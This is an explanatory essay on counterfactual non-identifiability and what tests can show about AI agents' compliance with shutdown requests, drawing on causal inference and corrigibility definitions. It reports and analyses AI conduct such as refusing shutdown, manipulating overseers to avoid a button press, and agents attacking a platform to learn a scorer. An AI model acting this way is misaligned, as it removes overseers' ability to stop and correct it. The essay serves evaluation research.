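# Counterfactual non-identifiability: what tests can and cannot show about an AI system's behaviour in other situations

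## Observations, experiments and counterfactuals defined

Counterfactual non-identifiability is a limit on what data can establish about cause and effect. A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different, for example that a patient would have lived without the drug. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation, such a claim is non-identifiable when two accounts of the underlying mechanisms fit all the data equally well but disagree about the claim. Settling it then requires an assumption about the mechanisms or a different kind of data, because more data of the same kind does not help.

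The limit matters for AI because developers judge AI systems largely by testing them, and then draw conclusions about behaviour outside the tests. An agent is an AI system that works through a task over many steps with little supervision. Suppose its operator asks it to shut down. We may want to know what the agent would do in a setting nobody has tried. Or the agent may have refused in a single run, which cannot be repeated, and we may want to know whether it would have complied in that run if the operator had explained the reason for the request. People often confuse these two questions, but the data fall short in a different way for each. Stating either question precisely requires the same small set of concepts.

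### A model of one shutdown request

The definitions start from a structural causal model. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines such a model as having four parts: a set of observed variables, a set of unobserved background factors (written U), an equation for each observed variable that computes it from its direct causes and the background factors, and a probability distribution over the background factors. A unit is one full setting of U, which corresponds to a patient in a medical study and to one run of an agent here. The equations are deterministic, so U fixes the value of every variable, and the only uncertainty is about which unit one has.

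For the shutdown request, let X be 1 if the request comes with a reason and 0 if it does not, and let Y be 1 if the agent complies and 0 if it carries on. Everything else about the run belongs to U, which in this toy version has just three parts (the numbers are invented):

- The work is urgent or routine, with equal probability.
- With probability 0.8 the operator follows the custom of the team, which is to explain a stop on urgent work and not to bother on routine work. Otherwise the operator does the reverse.
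- A roll of a ten-sided die stands for the random numbers that a language model uses when it picks its words.

The kind of work and the operator's habit together give X. For Y, the agent complies if the roll is no higher than a threshold, which depends on the work and on the request:

| | No reason (X = 0) | Reason (X = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Routine work | 9 | 10 |
| Urgent work | 5 | 7 |

So the agent complies less often on urgent work, and giving a reason raises compliance on both urgent and non-urgent work. The arithmetic is easiest to follow with 1,000 runs whose frequencies match the probabilities exactly.

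### One claim at each layer

Pearl sorts causal claims into three layers, which *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* pairs with seeing, doing and imagining.

The observational layer consists of claims about which things occur together. In 500 of the 1,000 runs, the request includes a reason. Of these, 400 involve urgent work and 100 routine work, and the agent complies in 280 of the urgent runs and all of the routine ones, or 76% overall. In the other 500 runs, the request gives no reason. Of these, 100 are urgent and 400 routine, and the agent complies in 50 of the urgent runs and 360 of the routine ones, or 82% overall. From these records alone, giving a reason appears to reduce compliance slightly.

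Claims in the interventional layer are about what happens when someone sets X from outside. The operation do(x) replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations and the distribution over U unchanged. A unit's potential response, Y_x, is the value of Y that the altered equations give for that unit. Every run therefore has two potential responses, Y_0 for the bare request and Y_1 for the request with a reason. Under do(X = 1), all 1,000 runs get a reason and the agent complies in 350 of the 500 urgent runs and all 500 routine ones, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 85%. P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) is 70%, so giving a reason raises compliance by fifteen percentage points. In the raw records, reasons appeared to lower compliance because operators give them mainly for urgent work, where the agent complies less often anyway.

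Claims in the counterfactual layer combine what happened in a unit with what would have happened in the same unit under a different setting. Suppose the operator sent a bare request (X = 0) and the agent refused (Y = 0). The probability that the agent would have complied in that same run, had the operator given a reason, is P(Y_1 = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0). This is a same-run counterfactual. Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, computes such quantities in three steps: abduction, action and prediction.

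Abduction means inferring U from what happened. In 90 of the 1,000 runs, the agent refuses a bare request. Of these, 40 are routine runs, where the roll must have been a 10, and 50 are urgent runs, where it was anything from 6 to 10. Urgent work makes up a fifth of all runs with a bare request but more than half of the refusals. Action means replacing the equation for X with X = 1. Prediction means running the equations forward again with the inferred U. The agent now complies in all 40 routine runs, since a 10 meets the new threshold, but in only 20 of the 50 urgent runs, those with a 6 or a 7. It therefore complies in 60 of the 90 runs, a probability of two thirds.

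That differs from both the 76% in the records and the 85% in the experiment because the abduction step takes into account that the agent has already refused, so the run is not an average one. Pearl gives a more extreme example, in which a fire needs both a struck match and oxygen, and a single fair coin determines whether both are present or both are absent. In an experiment where someone strikes a match regardless of the coin, the probability of a fire is one half. But in a situation where there is no fire, the coin must have left out the oxygen, so the counterfactual probability that striking a match would have started one is zero.

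The three layers can give equally different answers in less contrived settings. Bareinboim and colleagues model a drug that physicians prescribe only to some patients. Of the patients who take it, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. Yet 25% would survive if everybody took it, compared with 40% if nobody did. Of the untreated patients who died, only about 2% would have lived with the drug. The physicians were choosing well because they relied on a symptom that appears only in patients with a natural resistance to the disease, and the drug helps those patients.

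### What the data are for an AI system

Deployment logs are observational because operators decide whether to explain a stop based on the work at hand, which also affects what the agent does. A controlled test, where a tester sets the prompt or the environment, is interventional. The distinction depends on how X got its value, not on where the data were collected. A company that randomly varies the wording of a request among live users is therefore running an experiment. If a tester improvises the wording as the conversation goes, the data on wording are observational, even in a laboratory.

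Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, ran the shutdown example as a real experiment. They took recorded agent runs, cut each one off, inserted one of six fixed shutdown requests and recorded what the model did next. In one part of the study, which used 50 recorded sessions of developers working with a coding agent, they tested all six requests at the same cut-off points, so the kind of work could not influence which request the model got, unlike in the toy logs. Across seven models, non-compliance was 2.7% after a bare instruction to stop and 0.3% after a notice that the requesting team had cancelled the task and would not merge the changes.

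This result does not isolate the effect of giving a reason, because another of the six requests also gave one, an incident in production that needed the resources, and non-compliance after it was 2.4%. The requests also differ in wording and tone. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, state the general condition that the potential response under a treatment is well defined only if the treatment does not come in several versions with different effects. Giving a reason evidently does come in such versions. The experiment does establish the rate of compliance with each exact text, on work of the kind in those sessions.

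The counterfactual layer has no matching kind of record, because each run shows either Y_0 or Y_1, never both. The note on the three layers illustrates this with patients, who cannot take part in the same trial a second time without the drug. Software can be rerun, but a repeat is the same run only if the random numbers are also the same. *What is a counterfactual*, an introduction on the forum LessWrong, describes the extra difficulty of the third layer as having to know whether the altered run gets "the same" die roll or a new one.

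### Too little data, and data that cannot answer

A quantity is identifiable from given data and assumptions if it has the same value in every model consistent with both. Identifiability fails twice in the toy example.

In the logs, compliance is 76% after a reason and 82% after a bare request. The original model fits these figures, but another model fits them exactly too. In that model there is no hidden kind of work, operators give reasons at random, and a reason lowers compliance by six percentage points. The logs alone therefore do not identify the effect of a reason. A randomised test can distinguish the two models because they predict different results for it.

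Suppose the test gives results of 85% and 70%, and consider again the run in which the agent refused. The original model applies one roll of the die to whichever request arrives. In a rival model, the agent has two independent dice, one for requests with a reason and one for bare requests. Both models produce the same logs and test results, but they give different answers to the same-run counterfactual. In both, the forty routine refusals would have turned into compliance. Of the fifty urgent refusals, twenty would have done so in the original model and 35 in the rival, because the rival's second die is independent of the first and falls at 7 or below seven times in ten. The probability that the agent would have complied is therefore two thirds in the original model and five sixths in the rival. A million more test runs would measure the 85% and 70% more precisely but would not help choose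 between these two answers. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that experiments leave some counterfactuals undetermined in almost every structural causal model.

Wu and Wang (2026), in *Position*, attribute the problem to the difference between separate and joint distributions. A randomised test shows how often Y_1 equals 1 in some runs and how often Y_0 equals 1 in others. The counterfactual depends on how often particular values of Y_1 and Y_0 occur together in the same run, which randomisation does not reveal.

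Sampling error is a separate problem, which more runs can fix. The simplest case in safety testing is a clean record, meaning a set of trials with no failures. If an agent fails with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at 95% confidence, which is close to 3/n unless n is small. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact counts. It takes 29 clean trials to put the failure rate below one in ten, 299 for one in a hundred and 2,995 for one in a thousand. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how little a clean record reveals about rare failures. Getting no harmful answers to 520 prompts is 77% as probable at a true rate of one in a thousand as at one in two thousand, so the result barely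 separates the two rates. A clean record on 100,000 prompts would separate them beyond reasonable doubt.

The 3/n rule depends heavily on the trials being independent. In one condition of the shutdown experiment, where the model could not check who had sent the request, none of Grok 4.6's 300 responses on a set of software-repair tasks was non-compliant. Biyani and colleagues report a 95% interval from zero to zero because they computed intervals by resampling the tasks, and resampling a record without failures never produces one. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 1%. But the 300 responses come from 50 tasks with six requests each, and if responses within a task tend to have the same outcome, the effective number of trials is closer to 50 and the bound closer to 6%.

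Either bound holds only for the distribution that the testers sampled. In the same condition, the same model failed to comply 7.3% of the time on a benchmark of command-line tasks. (The two benchmarks also used different interfaces and scoring rules, so the difference in tasks may not fully explain the gap.) Running the software-repair tasks ten thousand times would have brought the bound for those tasks close to zero without revealing the failure rate on command-line tasks. This is another failure of identification, even though the question is not about a past run, because models of the agent that agree on every repair task can differ on command-line tasks.

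Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, show that the conclusions a set of test results supports can depend heavily on what the tests leave open. In their example, a dangerous task has four milestones, and an audit starts an agent ten times from just before each one. The agent fails every time. If each failure in deployment sends the agent back to the beginning, these results support the claim, at 97.5% confidence, that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, they support the same claim for only 10 attempts. Both figures also rest on what the paper calls the transport assumption, that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in deployment than it was from the prepared starting point, whatever has happened before. They note that the audit does not test this assumption.

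## Which questions about an AI system are counterfactual

The word "would" appears in two different kinds of question about an agent. An operator may want to know how often the agent would comply if someone asked it to stop in the middle of a database migration. The operator may also want to know whether the agent, after refusing an unexplained request last Tuesday, would have complied if that request had come with a reason. A tester can answer the first question by setting up a migration on a copy of the database, sending the request in a few hundred fresh runs, and counting how often the agent complies. A request with a reason is also easy to stage, but the tester cannot answer the second question with fresh runs because they do not have the same background factors as Tuesday's run.

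Writing a question in terms of potential responses shows which kind it is. Bareinboim and colleagues treat each subscript as a separate world, meaning a version of the model with that variable set from outside. An interventional claim stays within one world, while a counterfactual claim links two or more, counting the actual one, through the same unit. Applied to the toy model of the shutdown request, where X = 1 means that the request comes with a reason and Y = 1 that the agent complies, the sorting looks like this:

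| Question | In symbols | Worlds | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does the agent comply when operators choose to give a reason? | P(Y = 1 given X = 1) | The actual one | 76% |
| How often would it comply if every request came with a reason? | P(Y_1 = 1) | One | 85% |
| In runs where operators gave no reason, how often would it have complied with one? | P(Y_1 = 1 given X = 0) | Two | 94% |
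| In runs where it refused a bare request, how often would it have complied with a reason? | P(Y_1 = 1 given X = 0, Y = 0) | Two | 67% or 83% |
| In runs where it complied after a reason, how often would it have refused without one? | P(Y_0 = 0 given X = 1, Y = 1) | Two | 24% or 39% |

Where there are two answers, the lower comes from the original model and the higher from the rival model that has two independent dice and fits the same data.

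The data allow only one answer, 94%, even though the question involves two worlds. Operators give a reason in half of all runs, so the 85% from the experiment is the average of the rates in the two halves. In the half where operators gave a reason, setting X to 1 changes nothing, and the rate in the logs is 76%. The rate in the other half must then be 94%. Shpitser and Pearl (2012), in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, note that this algebra works for any cause with only two values. It stops working once the question also depends on whether the agent complied. The runs with a bare request then split into those where the agent complied and those where it refused, and the data give only the average of the two groups' rates, 94%, not each rate separately.

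So a question can be unanswered for two reasons. The first is that nobody has put the agent in the relevant situation, perhaps because it is dangerous or expensive to stage, or because the agent might notice the staging and behave differently. Existing data may leave such a question open, but a suitable experiment would answer it. The second is that the question is about how a particular run would have gone under another condition. Testers may have staged every relevant situation thousands of times and still not have that same run under the other condition.

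Both obstacles apply to some questions. Suppose an agent refuses to stop during a real outage, and its developer wonders whether a call from an engineer would have made it stop. If nobody has tested the agent in an outage, the developer could run drills to learn how often such calls work, but the drills would not show whether a call would have worked on that occasion.

The developer's decision determines which of these they need. The rates of 85% and 70% from the test are enough to decide whether operators should always give reasons. But the developer needs the same-run counterfactual to decide whether an operator's curt message is to blame for Tuesday's refusal.

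### Causes, harms and motives

Many counterfactual questions do not contain the word "would". Bareinboim and colleagues contrast whether an aspirin will cure a headache, which a trial can address, with whether the aspirin is what stopped a headache that has gone. Similarly, an agent that stops after a shutdown request may have been about to stop anyway because it had finished its work. On the simplest reading of "cause", the request caused the agent to stop only if the agent would have carried on without it, which is a claim about the same run in another world. The average effect does not determine how often a behaviour depended on its apparent cause. In the last row of the table, a reason raises compliance by fifteen percentage points in both models, but the share of compliant runs that depended on the reason is 24% in one and 39% in the other.

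Questions about harm are also counterfactual if harming people means leaving them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Shpitser and Pearl point out that no experiment can reveal how many of the people who died after a treatment would have lived without it. Similarly, suppose 10% of customers lose data when an AI agent obeys a request to stop, and 10% lose data when it ignores the request. If the same customers lose data either way, ignoring the request harms nobody. If they are different customers, ignoring it harms 10% of customers and spares another 10%. A test that compares the two rates gives the same result in both cases.

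Claims about motive also imply counterfactuals. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report from the evaluation organisation METR and the safety group Redwood Research, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined OpenAI agents that had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. They concluded that the agents’ main motive seemed to be learning how an automated scorer worked, rather than stealing answer keys. If so, agents that already understood the scorer would mostly have left Hugging Face alone, even if the answer keys were still there to steal.

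Investigators can test a claim of this kind only indirectly, by changing something in fresh runs and comparing rates. In *Why Did My Model Do That*, Aditya and Gerson did this with the language model Kimi K2.5. They asked it to improve a funding email for a company whose files showed that its main client used the product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. The model added a warning to investors in 65% of runs. The rate fell to 0% when the file held only routine content, so the surveillance material triggered the warnings. To find out what about the material mattered, they removed possible motives one at a time. Removing the ethical content lowered the rate to 35%, while removing either the legal concerns or the concern for investors lowered it by only about ten points. Removing several motives at once lowered it to about 3%.

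The edited prompts that Aditya and Gerson call counterfactuals are interventions in Pearl's terms. They show that the ethical content raises the rate of warnings, but not which of the 65 runs in a hundred would have gone differently without it. Aditya and Gerson also note that it is hard to know what an edit changes. Deleting the ethical content, for instance, may also make the legal position look less serious.

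Their results also make it harder to infer a counterfactual from a motive. Replacing Myanmar with Sweden had no effect on its own, but it lowered the rate noticeably once they had removed several other motives. If an agent has two motives and either would be enough, removing one changes nothing, even though both are real. An investigator who removes motives one at a time can therefore miss some.

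### Dispositions and the definition of corrigibility

Saying that an agent is disposed to comply with a shutdown request describes the agent as it is now, even if nobody ever asks it to stop. Philosophers have long linked dispositions to conditionals. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, being soluble is paired with the claim that the thing would dissolve in water. On the simplest analysis, "disposed to do Y when X happens" means "would do Y if X happened". The philosopher C. B. Martin's counterexample is the electro-fink, a device that can make a live wire go dead at the moment a conductor touches it. *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism* (Schrenk, 2010) explains that the wire is live, even though current would not flow if a conductor touched it. *Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis, 1997) describes the reverse case, where the trigger creates a disposition that was absent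 before. A shutdown request could likewise remove or create a disposition to comply if receiving it changes the agent. Tests measure whether the agent would comply if asked, which is what matters to an operator who needs it to stop, but they are weaker evidence of its disposition before the request.

Corrigibility, the property of accepting correction and shutdown, is a disposition in this broad sense. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, describe a corrigible agent informally as one that tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, including in any new agents it builds. They then turn to a simplified case, an agent with a shutdown button that always chooses the action with the highest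 expected utility. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and theirs has to meet five conditions:

1. It gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It gives the agent no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
4. It gives the agent an incentive to build other agents only insofar as those agents also obey shutdown commands.
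5. Otherwise, it makes the agent pursue its normal task.

Soares and colleagues knew of no utility function that met all five. The list is still a common reference point, and Nayebi (2026) defines corrigibility with a paraphrase of it.

An example with invented numbers shows what an incentive is here. Suppose the task is worth 10 if nobody presses the button, shutting down after a press is worth 4, and the chance of a press is 50%. The agent's expected utility is 7. If it puts effort into hiding its mistakes, the task is worth only 9, but the chance of a press falls to 10% and expected utility rises to 8.5, so the agent has an incentive to hide them. If shutdown is instead worth 16, behaving normally gives 13. Misbehaving badly enough to raise the chance of a press to 90% gives 15.3, even though it also reduces the task's value to 9, so the agent has an incentive to misbehave. If shutdown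 is worth exactly 10, neither strategy raises expected utility. Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, the agent has an incentive to prevent the press if the value of shutdown is too low and to cause it if the value is too high.

Each expected utility in this calculation is an average for a single world, the one where the agent takes the action in question. An incentive depends on how these averages compare, not on how any particular run would have turned out in two worlds. Anyone who knows the utility function and the agent's probabilities can check all five conditions this way.

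A tester who can only watch the agent is worse off, because they cannot always infer the agent's incentives from its behaviour. They can still check the observable part of three conditions in a single world. For the first, the tester presses the button and sees whether the agent shuts down, and for the fourth, whether everything the agent has built shuts down too. For the fifth, the tester leaves the button alone and measures how well the agent does its task, if necessary comparing this with the average results of other ways of doing it.

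The conditions against preventing and provoking a button press are harder to check. Soares and colleagues note that an action can make a press less likely without being manipulative. For example, an agent might take extra care to make a new subagent corrigible, which reassures the programmers, so they don't press the button. To judge whether the agent acted in order to avoid the press in that particular run, one has to know whether it would have taken the same care in a world where this made no difference to the programmers. A tester can compare how often agents take such care when it affects whether the button is pressed and when it doesn't, but this comparison has the same limits as the experiment with the funding email.

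### A definition in terms of behaviour

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) replaces incentives with conditions on the agent's behaviour and its consequences. In the paper's model, the agent first makes a decision that may influence a human. The human then either requests shutdown (H = 0) or does not (H = 1), the agent decides how to respond, and it is either shut down (S = 0) or still running. Carey and Everitt call an agent shutdown instructable, relative to a particular human, if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the human is vigilant.

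An agent is obedient if P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, meaning that it always shuts down when someone sets the shutdown request from outside. Checking this doesn't require comparing outcomes across possible worlds. The do-operator matters because an agent that talks people out of requesting shutdown will have no disobedience in its logs. Carey and Everitt define a weaker property, obedience on distribution, which requires only that the agent never keeps running after a request the human actually makes. Logs alone can provide evidence about this weaker property. To check full obedience, a tester must also send requests in situations where the human would not have sent one.

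Caution means that if the agent shut down in every run, the average result for the human would be no worse than neutral. This rules out an agent that avoids shutdown by making itself indispensable. Checking for caution also requires just one world, in which a tester shuts the agent down every time.

Vigilance means that the human requests shutdown whenever stopping the agent has a higher expected value than letting it proceed, given what the human knows at that point. Carey and Everitt compare averages over all runs in which the human has the same information, so testing for vigilance doesn't require knowing how any single run would have gone both with and without shutdown. A tester could shut the agent down in a random half of those runs, let it proceed in the rest and compare the average results.

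Carey and Everitt say their definition of shutdown instructability is easier to test because it requires no access to the agent's internals and no assumption about its design, such as that it maximises a utility function. Soares and colleagues' informal criteria forbid an agent to "attempt" manipulation, which Carey and Everitt say would require a formal account of intent. Judging the intent behind a particular action also usually means comparing the same run in two worlds, the actual one and a counterfactual one, which none of the three conditions for shutdown instructability requires.

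This definition is easier to test, but it allows an agent to manipulate people if it does enough good at the same time. Carey and Everitt's example is an agent that cures cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power. The conditions are also still hard to test. Vigilance and caution depend on what is truly good for the human, which nobody can measure directly. Obedience has to hold with probability one, so it fails if the agent ignores requests in even one kind of situation, and testers may never have staged that situation.

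Asking whether the human is really in control also involves comparing two worlds. Carey and Everitt imagine a chatbot that manipulates its user into requesting the opposite of what would be good for them and then does the opposite of what they request, so it shuts down exactly when it should. But if the user came to care only about being obeyed, the chatbot would go against their wishes every time. Carey and Everitt call an agent non-obstructive if having it around remains better than shutting it down after such a change in the human's values and behaviour. They prove that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change that preserves vigilance.

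They define a change as preserving vigilance if the human remains vigilant in every run where the human was vigilant before the change. Suppose experiments show that a human is vigilant in 90% of runs both before and after the change. These rates do not establish whether the change preserves vigilance, because it does so only if the lapses fall in the same runs, and they may fall in different ones. Other rates can settle the question. If vigilance falls to 80%, some runs must have lost it, so the change does not preserve vigilance. If the human is vigilant in every run after the change, the change does preserve vigilance.

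## Why experiments do not settle counterfactuals

An experiment measures how often an agent complies under each condition, but agents whose individual runs respond in opposite ways can have the same compliance rates. As before, X is 1 for a shutdown request with a reason and 0 for a bare request, and Y is 1 if the agent complies. The smallest example uses two coins. A tester flips one to choose X. The other, U, is an unobserved background factor that is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

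In model A, Y = U, so the agent complies if the hidden coin shows 1, whatever the request. In model B, Y = X xor U (exclusive or), so the agent complies if exactly one of X and U is 1. Perhaps this agent takes an explanation as a sign of a genuine request in some runs and of manipulation in others.

| | A, U = 0 | A, U = 1 | B, U = 0 | B, U = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare request | refuses | complies | refuses | complies |
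| Request with a reason | refuses | complies | complies | refuses |

In both models the agent complies with half of the bare requests and half of the requests with a reason. Suppose the tester gave a reason and the agent refused. In model A, U must have been 0, so the agent would have refused a bare request too. In model B, U must have been 1, so the agent would have complied with one. The probability that it would have complied is therefore 0 in one model and 1 in the other, and no number of further tests can provide evidence for either model over the other.

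Bareinboim and colleagues give an almost identical example about a patient who took a treatment and died. In one model the patient would have died anyway, and in the other the treatment was fatal. A trial that finds no effect of the treatment on survival fits both models.

An ordinary bet works the same way as Model B. Wang and colleagues repeat a textbook example in which a player who can win $10,000 by predicting a coin flip guesses heads and loses. Heads and tails win equally often, so an experiment would find that the guess makes no difference to the winning rate. Yet this player would have won by guessing tails. A lottery that ignores the guess and pays out on a hidden coin flip has the same winning rate, but a losing player would still have lost with a different guess. Someone who sees only guesses and payouts cannot tell the two games apart.

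### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues' causal hierarchy theorem proves that this kind of ambiguity is the normal case. Two models agree at a layer if every claim in that layer is true in both or false in both. Models A and B agree at the observational and interventional layers but disagree at the counterfactual one. An exception would be a case where a higher layer *collapses* to a lower one, meaning that every model that agrees with the true model at the lower layer also agrees with it at the higher layer. If the counterfactual layer collapsed to the interventional one, a tester could build any model that reproduced all the experimental results and use it to derive the correct counterfactuals, even if its mechanisms were wrong.

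Informally, the theorem is that the three layers remain distinct for almost every structural causal model. The formal version covers all models with a given finite set of observed variables and no causal loops. Bareinboim and colleagues treat models that agree on every counterfactual claim as the same model, and represent each as a list of probabilities, or a point in a finite-dimensional space. They prove that the points at which any layer collapses to a lower one have Lebesgue measure zero, which means they take up no volume, just as a line on a sheet of paper takes up no area. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over this space would therefore have zero probability of a collapse.

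When one two-valued cause precedes one two-valued effect, there are eight types of run, depending on which request the agent gets, whether it would comply with a bare request and whether it would comply with one that gives a reason. The proportions of the eight types add up to one, so seven numbers describe the model completely. The logs provide three, because the proportions of the four combinations of request and response also add up to one. The experiment adds two compliance rates, leaving two numbers undetermined.

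Each of the two missing numbers is the overlap between two groups of runs. Among runs with a bare request, the data show how many comply and how many would have complied if given a reason, but not how many belong to both groups. The same overlap is missing among runs with a reason. The two groups are identical in model A and have no runs in common in model B.

Logs and experiments can together determine some counterfactuals. In the earlier toy example, they showed that in 94% of the runs with a bare request, the agent would have complied if given a reason. Bareinboim and colleagues' corollary that answering questions at one layer requires knowledge from that layer or a higher one is therefore too strong if read literally. The theorem guarantees only that logs and experiments leave some counterfactual claims undetermined, so each claim has to be checked separately.

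### How the proof works

The proof has to show that observations do not determine experimental results and that experimental results do not determine counterfactuals. Bareinboim and colleagues prove the first claim for every model by constructing another model that produces the same logs but different results in some experiment.

If some variables in the true model affect others, the new model can be one in which no variable affects another. A single background factor picks a complete record, such as "reason given, agent refused", as often as that record appears in the logs, and every variable takes its value from the record. In the toy logs, the agent complied in 790 of 1,000 runs. The new model reproduces those logs exactly, but if someone chooses which request to send, the agent in this model complies 79% of the time either way, rather than 85% with a reason and 70% without.

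If no variable in the true model affects any other, the new model needs an effect that the logs do not reveal. The following example is adapted from Bareinboim and colleagues to shutdown requests. Two coins are hidden, and the operator gives a reason only when they match. The agent complies if the first coin is 1. It would also comply if given a reason when the first coin is 0 and the second is 1, but the operator never gives one then because the coins do not match. The logs therefore show no connection between reasons and compliance. If someone gave a reason in every run, compliance would rise from one half to three quarters.

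Showing that experiments do not settle counterfactuals is harder, because most changes to a model's equations also change some experimental result. Bareinboim and colleagues solve this by swapping responses between background settings. Suppose that in 1,000 runs of model A, 500 would comply with a request whether or not it included a reason, and 500 would refuse either way. We pick 50 runs from each group and exchange their responses to a bare request, but keep their responses to a request with a reason. The 50 that always complied now comply only with a reason, and the 50 that always refused now comply only without one. Each swap removes one compliant response to a bare request and adds another, so the compliance rate for each kind of request stays at 50%. Swapping all 500 pairs turns model A into model B.

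| | Model A | 50 swaps | 500 swaps (model B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that comply either way | 500 | 450 | 0 |
| Runs that refuse either way | 500 | 450 | 0 |
| Runs that comply only with a reason | 0 | 50 | 500 |
| Runs that comply only without a reason | 0 | 50 | 500 |
| Compliance with a bare request | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Compliance with a reason | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that a run refused after a reason would have complied without one | 0% | 10% | 100% |

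The same method works in larger models as long as the variables have some non-trivial probabilistic relationship. Bareinboim and colleagues apply it to their model of a drug that physicians prescribe based on one symptom, hypertension. Some patients survive only if they get the drug. Most physicians prescribe it when hypertension is present, but a few prescribe it when hypertension is absent. A patient of the first kind of physician may therefore survive with hypertension but would have died without it, and the reverse is true for a patient of the second kind.

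Bareinboim and colleagues take 0.5% of the population from each of these two groups and replace them with equal numbers of patients who would survive either way and patients who would die either way. The records and the results of all experiments stay the same, including experiments that induce or prevent hypertension. But the probability that a patient would survive both with and without hypertension rises by half a percentage point.

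Redrawing an outcome instead of swapping it also changes the counterfactuals, as in the earlier rival model that used a separate die for each request. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a player rolls two dice and records their sum and difference. Suppose the dice show 6 and 1, so the sum is 7 and the difference is 5. In the original game, the sum would still have been 7 if someone had falsely recorded the difference as 0. In the rival version, recording a false difference causes the sum to be redrawn, so the probability of a 7 is one fifth. The redraw leaves the overall frequency of each sum unchanged, so no experiment distinguishes the two versions.

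### When experiments do settle counterfactuals

Exceptions exist even though they have no volume. Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of a model in which X is a fair coin and Y = X. For the shutdown request, this is an agent that always complies when given a reason and never complies without one. Any model that reproduces these two rates must have Y = X in every run, since a run that responded differently would move one of the rates away from 0% or 100%. All runs therefore respond in the same way, which leaves no differing responses to swap. If this agent refused a request without a reason, it would certainly have complied if given one.

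Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, point out that in any fully deterministic model, the interventional probabilities determine all the counterfactual ones. They also construct a random model, with infinitely many variables, where this is true. In that model, each variable after the first is a coin flip if someone sets all the earlier ones to 0, and is certain to be 1 otherwise. A simpler example is an agent that always complies when given a reason, but complies with only half of all bare requests. Its behaviour is partly random, but whenever it refuses a bare request, it would have complied if the operator had given a reason.

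Part of their proof also works as a check on a single system. If the agent refused in some but not all of the runs with a bare request, and would have refused in some but not all of those same runs if the operator had given a reason, then the data do not determine what share of the refusals a reason would have prevented. Logs and an experiment are enough to calculate both proportions. In the toy example they are 18% and 6%, so the system meets both conditions, and two models that fit its data imply different shares, two thirds and five sixths. If testers choose the request at random, they need only the two compliance rates to run the check. The share is undetermined whenever both rates are strictly between 0% and 100%.

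### Assumptions that data cannot verify

Ibeling and Icard prove that a tester cannot verify from data that a system is one of the exceptions. They count a hypothesis as verifiable if there is a sequence of statistical tests, for larger and larger samples, whose probability of accepting the hypothesis approaches one if it is true and never exceeds a fixed bound if it is false.

By this standard, "the agent sometimes refuses after a reason" is verifiable, because a single refusal proves it, but "the agent never refuses after a reason" is not. Suppose a test with 1,000 runs almost always accepts the second hypothesis for an agent that never refuses. It will also almost always wrongly accept it for an agent that refuses once in a million runs. A larger sample would catch this agent but not one that refuses even more rarely.

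Ibeling and Icard suppose that the tester gets a result from every conceivable experiment at every step. They show that even with all this data, a hypothesis is verifiable only if it is an open set in the topological sense. Roughly, this means that if the hypothesis is true of a system, it must also be true of every system whose experimental results are similar enough.

The experimental results that determine all counterfactuals form a *meager* set, which is topologically negligible. A meager set contains no nonempty open set. So however closely a tester's measurements match those of a system whose results determine every counterfactual, they also fit some systems whose results do not. Ibeling and Icard conclude that logs and experiments cannot verify any assumption that would let a tester infer arbitrary counterfactuals from them. This holds even if the tester knows the order in which the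 variables occur.

Data can refute some of these assumptions. A single refusal after the agent is given a reason shows that it does not always comply when given one. Different compliance rates for the two requests show that the request makes a difference in some runs. But if the rates are equal, as in models A and B, no experiment can refute the assumption that the request makes no difference in any run, even if it is false. Support for that assumption then has to come from knowledge of how the agent works.

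### Does "almost every model" include engineered systems?

The theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues describes what follows from data alone, when nothing is known about the mechanisms. They say explicitly that it is not a general impossibility result for causal inference. Much of the field studies what data can establish when combined with modest assumptions, such as a diagram of which variables affect which. If scientists know the mechanisms completely, as Bareinboim and colleagues suggest may be possible in molecular biology or Newtonian physics, they can calculate any counterfactual.

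"Almost every" also describes volume in a space of possible models, not the systems that people build. Engineers often build in exact certainties rather than drawing designs at random from a smooth distribution, and models with such certainties take up no volume. Suppose an operating system ends an agent's process whenever it receives a stop signal, regardless of what the agent is doing. For any past run without a signal, an engineer who knows this mechanism can say that a signal would have stopped the agent.

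Wang and colleagues show how much the choice of model space can matter for a different assumption, called faithfulness. A probability distribution is faithful to a causal diagram if the only independences between its variables are those the diagram implies. A distribution drawn at random from one natural family is faithful with probability one, but in a second family almost no distribution is faithful to any diagram. They add that near-violations of faithfulness can take up a substantial volume even when exact violations take up none. Similarly, a system may be close to an exception without being one. If an agent complies with 99.9% of requests that come with a reason, experiments do not determine its counterfactuals exactly, but they may leave little room for disagreement.

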